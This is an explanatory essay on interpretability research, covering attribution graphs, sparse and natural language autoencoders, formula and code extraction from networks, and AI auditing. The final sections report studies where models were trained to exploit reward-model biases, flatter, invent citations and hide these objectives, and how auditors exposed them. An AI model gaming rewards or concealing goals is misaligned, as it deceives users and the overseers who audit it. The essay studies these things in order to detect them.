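Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, and the words "capital" and "state" contributed to a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together activated features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", so the model combined two steps of reasoning with a shortcut.

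When the researchers suppressed the Texas features, the model became less likely to answer "Austin". They then replaced those features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this, so the two-step account is convincing.

The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said that even their successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanisms. Without the corrections in step 3, the largest replacement model they tested matched the original's most likely next token only half the time. The corrections make the output match, but nobody can interpret them, so a graph whose main paths run through them explains little.

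Because the graph copies the attention pattern, it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that word. It also omits inactive features, even if the answer depended on their being inactive, and it applies to only one prompt.

Bushnaq and colleagues also extract pieces from the attention weights. In their model, one piece responds to forms of "to be" and another to the word "it". Together they let attention detect phrases such as "it is", with the computation spread over several attention heads.

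Transcoder features may also have less of an advantage over a network's own neurons than they seem to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of a network's neurons and trained a single layer of weights to correct their output. This replacement matched the original network's predictions better than transcoders did. The transcoders still reproduced the activations more accurately, so part of what they capture apparently has no effect on what the model does. Outside researchers can now check results like this more easily because McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

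### Activations in plain English

Since late 2025, researchers have increasingly trained language models to describe activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such model, the activation oracle, which is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. The oracle might, however, guess a plausible answer from the question rather than the activations.

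Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, reduce this risk by splitting the work between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes activations from Llama-3.1-8B and passes on only the 16 most active of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder, which is another language model, receives those concepts and a question. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful in general. Both learn by predicting web text. The encoder gets the activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder predicts the next 16.

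People can check the decoder's answer against the concepts behind it. When Llama refused a harmful request, its response typically cited the user's safety, while the decoder's answer cited legal liability. Concepts about liability were active, so liability may have been a hidden reason for the refusal, but this is not proven. The concepts are not always so clear. In one example, the decoder had to report whether Llama assumed the user was a man, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

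Natural language autoencoders do without a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for text that allows a close match. The researchers measure success as

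variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation)

with both errors averaged over many activations. Before this training, both copies learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the finished pair also works on lightly retrained versions of the same model, with little loss.

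This procedure does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in several other ways.

They first tested whether the two copies shared a private code. If the verbaliser hid information in its choice or order of words, rewording the text would destroy that information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in the text's ordinary meaning.

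They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the second line no longer mentioned a rabbit, and it ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

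Adding an activation made from the word "mouse" might only make the model more likely to write "mouse". In a better test, a user asked for an odd number while the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although neither word names a kind of number. But this behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

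A third check used an attribution graph. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem and influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output.

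### True themes and false details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. Those for the rabbit couplet quoted an introductory line that did not exist, and those for a passage on Korean royal history named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims which recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes or intends, which matter more for safety.

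In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied such claims in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first showed that descriptions can reveal knowledge the model fails to report. Qwen identified the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. The same was true of a book's period and a blogger's age.

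Bazzani and Mossing then tested whether a description reveals *why* the model gave an answer. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If Qwen chose a wrong option, they removed the square to see whether it had influenced the answer, and a judge had to work this out from the description alone. The judge's performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method raised it further. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which such descriptions were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions therefore failed a test close to the test of faithfulness proposed in the first section.

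Longer training could make the descriptions less useful. Even as the reconstruction score kept improving, the descriptions mentioned the intermediate steps of mathematical problems less often and revealed less about a book's period. This may be because copying the surrounding text helps the reconstructor more than describing what the model is doing with it. Rewarding true claims in the last 50 training steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

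Compute also limits the method. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Sparse autoencoders need much less compute to run. They also perform only simple operations on the activation, so they have less room to introduce false information than the verbaliser, which is itself a language model whose workings nobody can read.

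### Are the features really there?

If a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, training a second dictionary on the same data should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders for a layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues include this instability among the method's failure modes.

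Defenders can reply that different dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well, and that a feature from one dictionary can pass an intervention test even if another doesn't contain it. This reply works well for someone explaining one behaviour, but poorly for someone trying to show that a network has no feature for deception, because the next dictionary might contain one.

Features can also split and absorb one another, and the toy dictionary shows why. Add a fifth entry, "French food", with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). At a strength of 5, it reproduces (3, 0, 4) by itself. The error is still 0.04, but the sum of the strengths falls from 7 to 5, so the loss falls from 0.11 to 0.09. Training will therefore favour the new entry even if the network handles "French" and "food" separately. The "French" entry then does not activate on French recipes, an effect researchers call absorption,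 and an analyst who relies on it to find French text will miss them. In a larger dictionary, the "French" entry may split into French food, French law, French football and so on.

Matryoshka training partly prevents this by requiring a small part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, which forces that part to keep general features. Bushnaq and colleagues report a more complete solution. When they increased the number of pieces available from half their usual number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given. The method requires unnecessary pieces to be harmless when on, but a narrow piece that duplicates part of another would add its effect a second time whenever both were on. The result suggests that splitting comes from how people train dictionaries and is not evidence that networks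 lack stable parts, although the models tested were small.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for mechanisms is mistaken from the start. They say researchers want to explain a model whose weights fill terabytes in terms short enough for a person to grasp, ideally about a paragraph. They reason that if such an explanation existed, someone could probably have built a far smaller model. Any account shorter than the model must leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases, where no simple rule works and much of the danger lies.

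Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They would rather study patterns of activity across the whole network, and find and adjust directions that correspond to traits such as honesty.

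The argument about size is weaker when people only want to look up the parts they need, as in the phone directory described earlier. Labels of 60 characters for the GPT-4 dictionary's 16 million entries would fill about a gigabyte, but searching them for "deception" would take seconds. A single answer can also have a short explanation, as in the Dallas example, even if the whole model does not.

However, the substitution tests support the argument about unusual cases. The parts that people have isolated reproduce the performance of a model trained with a fraction of the compute, and much of what the full model learned from the additional compute is probably knowledge of rarer patterns. An analyst who examines only the reconstruction and finds nothing alarming therefore can't rule out problems in what it omits.

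Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he disputes that capable models must be impossible to understand. He argues that networks should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also disputes that analysis never improves models. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who used it to find a leading image classifier in 2013, and the more recent discovery of circuits that continue repeated patterns, which helped researchers design better alternatives to transformers.

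Potts thinks Sutton's Bitter Lesson counts only against building human knowledge into a system, so it doesn't rule out improving a network by studying how it works. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each word, found the limits of the existing scheme and designed one that handles much longer texts, without assuming anything about what the texts would contain. Potts counts informal study of this kind as interpretability, which makes the field's record look better than it would under a narrower definition.

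Potts's biggest concession is on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. If asked to vouch for a model, Potts would rely first on extensive adversarial testing and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders in audits before releasing models, so interpretability now has more of a track record in safety work than it did when Potts wrote.

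### Do more capable networks become easier to read?

Chris Olah, one of the founders of research on circuits, has suggested that networks may not simply get harder to interpret as they become more capable. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In Olah's account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat better ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts should become crisper and more familiar. Beyond that point, the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people. Olah's main evidence was that the image network InceptionV1 had seemed easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

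Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested the rising part of this curve in 2023. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and others that did not, then asked them to predict which of two new images would activate it. Across nine vision models, units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. None of the modern networks did better than InceptionV1, and some did worse. This is fairly direct evidence against the conjecture for single units, but larger networks could still represent crisp concepts as directions spread over many units.

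For language models the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues kept the number of active entries fixed and needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy on larger models of the GPT-4 family. This is consistent with better models having more concepts, but leaves open whether each concept is clearer. The added loss in the Pythia models fell between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters and then more than doubled at 6.9 billion, so it showed no consistent trend with size.

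Natural language autoencoders offer a little support for Olah's view. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained the right information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the three autoencoders differed in training budget as well as in the model they described. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is also a copy of the model under study, so a more capable model could get better descriptions even if its activations were no easier for people to read.

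Capability does not seem to determine how alien a network's methods are. Nanda's tiny clock network used a method that no person would choose for the task. But Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and used them to select positions for four grandmasters to study. All four then did better on new positions that involved the same concepts. Experts can therefore learn, with effort, at least some ideas from beyond the human peak of Olah's curve.

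## Turning what a network has learned into equations and programs

Someone who accepts the search claim in the trade-off argument can still hope to train a network, translate it into equations, rules or code, and then use the translation in place of the network. This requires more than the analysis in the last section, because the translation has to perform the network's task as well as describe the network.

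### Fitting a formula to part of a network

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. Scientists mostly use it on measurements, but *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that applies it to any part of a trained network.

The software runs the network on sample data and records the chosen part's inputs and outputs. It then evolves a population of random formulas by repeatedly picking the better of two and altering a copy, for example by swapping an operation or exchanging a piece with another formula. It keeps the most accurate formula found at each length.

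Suppose that the part receives the distance r between two particles, and the search returns these candidates. (The figures are invented.)

| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | – |
| 2 ÷ r | 3 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 3 ÷ (r × r) | 5 | 0.010 | 1.50 |
| 3 ÷ (r × r) + 0.01 × r | 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The length counts every number, variable and operation. The score measures how much each formula improves on the one before it, relative to the length it adds:

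score = ln(previous error ÷ new error) ÷ added length

The software chooses the third formula, which has the highest score. The fourth cuts the error by only a tenth and uses four more symbols. The user can then replace the original part of the network with the chosen formula, and train the rest a little more to make up for any error.

Tan and colleagues tried this on simulated particles. They trained a network in which one component computes the influence of each particle on another and a second computes the resulting motion. Symbolic regression on the first component recovered the correct force law in all four systems they tested, including springs and electric charges. A direct search of the raw data failed. If there are 1,000 candidate formulas for the force and 1,000 for the motion, a direct search has to consider a million combinations, because the data show only their joint effect.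 The trained network supplies separate values for each component, so the two formulas can be searched for separately, with only 2,000 candidates in total.

In another test, a network learned how heat spreads along a rod from just ten temperature readings and the general equation for heat flow. The search turned the network into sin(3.144x) × e^(−1.981t), where x is the position and t the time. The exact solution is sin(3.142x) × e^(−1.974t). The result is the solution of an equation the network was given, so it is not a new discovery.

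A formula can predict better than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one simulated path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The network predicted that path best, but the formulas extracted from it made much smaller errors across 200 new paths. The network had apparently learned quirks of its one path that the formulas left out. In this case, readability did not reduce accuracy on new paths, but three short equations govern the Lorenz system, so accurate short formulas were possible.

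A good fit doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Tan and colleagues also asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to multiply three-digit numbers, and fitted a formula to its answers. For a × b they got

b × (a + 1 ÷ (1.66 − 31.3 sin a))

For 193 × 374, the formula gives about 72,194, while the right answer is 72,182. So it describes a model that multiplies almost correctly. But the model is unlikely to compute the sine of 193. The search could use only a handful of operations, and a sine is a convenient way to imitate irregular errors.

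### Replacing layers of a language model

The same team replaced MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 of them. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers, far too many variables for symbolic regression, so the researchers kept only the 32 directions in which the inputs varied most and the 8 in which the outputs varied most. They then fitted one formula to each output direction. They replaced the least important blocks first. The table shows their results converted to loss; the original model's loss was 2.38.

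| Blocks replaced | Gain in speed | Loss with formulas | Loss with the blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 2.59 | 2.68 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 2.84 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 3.42 | 3.94 |

The last column matters most. Deleting four blocks adds 0.30 to the loss, and replacing them with formulas adds 0.21, so the formulas preserve only about 30% of what the blocks contributed. This fraction, the loss recovery, ranges from 0.20 to 0.34 across the table, which covers the blocks whose removal harms the model least. Replacing the network's second block raised the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from about 11 to almost 2,000.

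Most of the drop in performance came from compressing the blocks' inputs and outputs to eight directions, rather than from the formulas. When the researchers applied the same compression but kept the original blocks, the model did equally badly or worse. Eight directions can't carry everything a block passes on, as we would expect if the model stores thousands of features in superposition.

Tan and colleagues conclude that their hybrids with up to seven replaced blocks offer some of the best combinations of speed and accuracy among models of similar size. Their own measurements support this only up to four. With five blocks replaced, the hybrid has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B, which runs 14% faster. (The comparison is rough, since the two models divide text into tokens differently.)

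The altered model is also probably no easier to understand. The variables in the formulas are directions of high variance that nobody has named, the same problem as with Wentworth's unlabelled graphs. The experiment is more promising for saving computation than for understanding a language model.

### From a recurrent network to Python

An earlier project automated the entire translation for much simpler networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a program called MIPS that turns a recurrent network into Python. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS works in four stages:

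1. Find the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its answers.
3. Work out which whole numbers or bits the hidden state stands for.
4. Find short formulas for the next state and the output, and insert them into a Python template.

Suppose a hidden state with one entry only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. In its third stage, MIPS infers from this pattern that the hidden state encodes a whole number.

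The hidden states of a network that had learned to add binary numbers fell into four tight clusters, which could be represented by two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The resulting program takes two digits and the previous carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. This is the column addition taught in school. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1), the rightmost column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third gives 1, so the result is 100 (4). The researchers then used Dafny, a verification tool, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could have established for the network.

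The second stage shows that a program can be hard to read even when it is written in Python. One network had learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS translated it into a program whose variables started at values such as 198 and 483, with updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. The loan network was also hard to read when we replaced h₁ and h₂ with their sum and difference.

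MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer each program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Current language models are far better at programming, so this comparison is now of historical interest. MIPS's failures are more informative because Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that a network could not learn perfectly. In all 30 failures, a network had learned the task, but MIPS could not extract the solution.

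Some networks' hidden states were slightly blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the table of states, so no exact formula fit it. Other networks stored a continuous quantity where MIPS needed whole numbers, as in the task of finding which number had appeared most often. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in base 3.

The method would also be hard to scale. To decide which cluster stands for which bits, MIPS tries every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The largest hidden state in the study had 81 entries, compared with 4,096 in Steerling-8B.

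### Rules that imitate a network

A doctor might accept a rule list that imitates a good network. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small networks on three tables of patient data, then evolved lists of if-then rules to reproduce the networks' predictions. For comparison, they used an older program, EVOTER, to evolve rules from the patients' actual diagnoses. They kept patients with extreme measurements out of training to test how each model performed on unfamiliar cases.

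The lists that imitated networks averaged between 39 and 197 conditions when evolution selected only for accuracy. Selecting for brevity as well cut the averages to between 1.5 and 14, with little or no loss of accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the short lists when training covered the middle 80% of the data.

| | Network | Rules from the network | Rules from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical patients | 100% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
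| Breast cancer, extreme patients | 75.9% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| Heart disease, typical patients | 88.8% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Heart disease, extreme patients | 77.7% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| Diabetes, typical patients | 74.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| Diabetes, extreme patients | 69.2% | 69.8% | 70.9% |

Short rules did about as well as the networks on typical patients, except for breast cancer, and better on extreme ones. Their advantage on extreme patients depends on how much data the network was trained on. When training covered 95% of the breast cancer data, the network scored 98.7% on the remaining patients and the rules scored 93.0%.

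However, learning from the network brought no clear benefit. Kodavanti and colleagues made 18 such comparisons. Short rules that imitated a network did better in 8, and short rules evolved directly from the data did better in 10. Without the reward for brevity, the imitating rules had done better in 15 of the 18. The researchers suggest that a network smooths out noise in the diagnoses, which keeps the rules from fitting that noise. If so, rewarding brevity does the same without a network. This agrees with the earlier results on tables, where people had already done much of the interpretation by choosing the columns.

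The rules also work better as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it. On extreme breast cancer patients they were right 92.5% of the time and the network 75.9%, so the two must have disagreed about at least one patient in six. The higher accuracy should please a hospital, but an investigator trying to learn why the network had misdiagnosed someone would often find that the rules gave a different diagnosis.

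Imitating a network is most useful when the original data are gone. Kodavanti and colleagues simulated this by feeding the networks random inputs and evolving rules from the outputs. Accuracy on typical heart patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. Random inputs include combinations of measurements that no patient has, for which the network had never learned sensible outputs.

### Learn with a network, run verified code

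In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply this idea to the most capable AI. They argue that a network's great advantage is in learning, because training can improve it through small adjustments, which a search through Python programs can't do. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it just as fast. They therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing a network with verified code that does the same thing.

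Their plan has AI discover the algorithm, write it as code and prove that the code meets a specification, which people write with help from AI. Secure hardware then runs a powerful program only if it comes with a valid proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for the formal language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python.

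Finding proofs is harder, but dividing them into parts helps. A proof that depends on 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates. If it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million.

Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. A language model could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down the laws of motion. They worry that this might require an AI at or above human level, which could be too late for a safety measure. Or a separate AI could study the network's internals and convert them into code. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, was a first attempt at the second approach.

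The claim about performance holds only if the conversion succeeds. A program that merely multiplied the same matrices would be no easier to verify than the network. A useful program has parts that can be used in a proof, and proponents of the trade-off argument dispute that such a program exists for language. In the attempts described here, conversion worked well for force laws and binary addition, but badly for the MLP blocks of a small language model.

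They also argue that leaving a property unproved is dangerous. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof can show that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI might find it. But the hardness results for compact circuits suggest that even when a proof exists, it may be far too long for anyone to find.

Writing the specification is another obstacle. A rule that nobody may get into a computer without valid credentials is easy to state formally, and Tegmark and Omohundro sensibly propose starting with goals of that kind. They leave open how to formalise a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct.

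### A world-model compressed into readable code

Ruthenis also wants to let any process do the learning, as long as the product is symbolic. *Research Agenda* aims for a model of the world, much larger than a verified program, that people can search for knowledge they don't yet have, such as how to enhance human intelligence.

The argument starts from chunking, the habit of understanding a complex thing part by part. Chunking also lets us reason from the whole to one part. To predict how a political crisis will affect one company, an analyst can work out its effect on the economy and then on that company, without modelling every other company. Ruthenis infers that this is possible because the world's small parts are nearly independent of each other once we know the state of the larger thing they belong to.

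If that is right, compressing the data should reveal the chunks. Suppose it takes 500 symbols to describe a chair and a dataset contains 1,000 chairs. Describing each one separately takes 500,000 symbols, while defining "chair" once and using a five-symbol name for each takes 5,500. A good enough compressor would therefore define chairs, then broader categories such as furniture, storing each shared pattern only once.

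To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people understand, such as Python. A compressor could still include a neural network, since a few lines of Python can define one, but every weight would count towards the length. If the world has an orderly structure, an orderly description should be shorter, and the compressor would choose it. If the best description uses concepts unfamiliar to us, the compressor would have to define them from simpler ones, so people could follow the definitions from Python upwards.

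This is a clever answer to the worry that a symbolic system might be as opaque as a network, but it assumes the point in dispute. If much of what a capable system knows consists of millions of weak regularities, the shortest Python description might well include a long table of numbers. Extreme compression also tends to make code cryptic. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes practical adjustments will fix it.

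No program can find the shortest description of every dataset, so the plan needs a good approximation at a reasonable price. Ruthenis points out that people build such models with the computing power of a brain. The agenda divides the remaining work into three problems:

- **Learning abstractions:** finding the function that leads from cells to an organism, or from people to a nation. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed.
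- **Recognising them again:** the same cells in your eye respond to a tree one moment and a car the next, so the link between data and abstractions keeps changing. Ruthenis had an idea of how to handle this but no formal version.
- **Sorting the data:** learning an abstraction takes many examples of it, but picking out those examples takes some knowledge of the abstraction. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for breaking this circle.

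### Four GPT generations

Ruthenis takes human understanding as proof that a readable world-model is possible. One commenter replied that people can't read most of their own world-model. Fluent speakers often can't state the rules of their grammar, and good scientists can't fully explain their taste in research problems. Ruthenis answered that the part people can consciously use includes the concepts of cats and trees and every result of science, and that an equally readable superhuman model would teach us a great deal.

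The commenter agreed, but thought that such a model would still be far less capable than an ordinary AI. The commenter guessed, stressing the uncertainty, that the loss would be about four GPT generations, so a readable world-model extracted from GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. If each generation takes roughly 100 times as much computation as the last, that is a factor of 100 million, compared with 100 to 1,000 for OpenAI's sparse models. The estimate is an informed critic's guess and isn't based on any measurement.

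Byrnes objected that a world-model needs goals to decide what to learn, because there are endless facts to discover even about wrinkled shirts, such as whether the wrinkles in wool depend on what the sheep ate. Ruthenis would have people make those choices by selecting the data. The model also wouldn't need to store every possible idea in advance. People can picture a triangular lightbulb by combining two concepts they already have, and an operator could combine concepts in a readable model the same way to explore inventions.

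A program synthesis researcher said that the agenda would require a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that before the car, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding. The researcher accepted that new approaches can change what is possible, but couldn't see what was new about this one, since people in the field had been using neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years. Ruthenis preferred to answer in private, because a powerful compression method could also be used to build dangerous AI.

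Another critic argued that developers will get more from scaling up opaque models, because computing power grows exponentially and the supply of researchers doesn't. Ruthenis answered that under the plan people would only do the final reading, and they could go straight to the modules they need, as people do with Wikipedia articles. The critic doubted that the other steps could be automated before AI could do AI research by itself.

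These replies make it plausible that a readable world-model could exist, but they give much less reason to think anyone knows how to produce one.

### Models that write small world-models

Language models can already write small world-models as code. In 2024, Tang, Key and Ellis described an agent called WorldCoder that explores simple environments, such as grid puzzles, and keeps revising a Python program that predicts what each action will do. It needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning. *One Life to Learn* describes a system that does something similar with only one attempt at an unfamiliar environment.

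In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to turn a game's written rules and some example play into a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes their results. A conventional search algorithm then used the program to look ahead. They tested this method on ten games, four of them newly invented. In nine of the ten, it matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

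So a readable world-model can beat a large network in the right circumstances. People can also correct it by hand, since a wrong rule appears as a wrong line of code. But games have exact and fairly short rules, so a compact program was bound to exist, as it was for the Lorenz system. These results support the hope that networks can do the searching that the builders of Cyc could not. But we can't infer from them how long a program would have to be to capture what a language model has learned about people, or whether anyone could read it.

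### A proof from an opaque system

In some fields, people can check a product completely without understanding the system that produced it. On December 2 and 3, 2026, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two papers on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a 1984 prediction in number theory. The papers total 261 pages, and Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on Gemini 4, generated the arguments, as Faisal reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). The main paper proves one case of the conjecture, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

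The conjecture is about how unique prime factorisation fails. Ordinary whole numbers have only one factorisation into primes, but if we also allow multiples of √−5, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and neither can be factored further. Every number system of this type has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The 5-torsion part of the group consists of the elements that give the identity element when five copies are combined. The number of these elements is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). The new theorem is that their average number, taken over all imaginary quadratic fields (the systems built from square roots of negative numbers), is exactly 2. This would happen, for instance, if three quarters of the systems had 1 such element and the rest had 5.

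新智元 reports that Cogentic also wrote the main theorems of both papers in Lean, a formal language, and that all the code passed Lean's checks. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statements mean what they intended, but to accept these proofs they don't need to trust Cogentic or know how its opaque network found them.

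That is the arrangement Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for, and it shows that AI can now find very difficult proofs. But Cogentic was not translated into equations or a program, and Gemini 4 is still a network. The proof reveals almost nothing about how it chose its approach, what it would do if nobody checked its work, or whether it has goals that its developers don't know about, since a deceptive system could submit the same valid proof as an honest one.

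A check also covers only what the specification mentions. A program proven to sort a list of patients correctly might still send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it. Much of what people ask of AI, such as honest advice to a patient, has no formal specification.

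## What knowledge of a model's internals has added in practice

Some developers already search a model's internals for hidden goals before releasing it, although they understand only a small part of what they see. To judge how much this partial understanding adds, we need to know what they could have learned from the model's behaviour alone.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Anthropic gave a version of its model Claude a secret objective and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, instead of doing what users wanted. Anthropic taught the model 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained it to exploit them. It then trained the model to conceal the objective when asked.

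According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025), three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages to the model and failed despite extensive efforts.

The comparison between teams doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because every team that had the weights also had the training data. One method that required neither was to make Claude write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Claude had been trained to keep secrets only on the assistant's side of the conversation, and the simulated user sometimes revealed everything the assistant had been trained to hide. Researchers also found sparse autoencoder features that became active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent requests.

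People can play this game only once, since they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played it many times from the same starting point. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the developers had used the same game to improve their agents, so these rates may overstate how well the agents would do on a new model.

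### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample than a single secret. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total.

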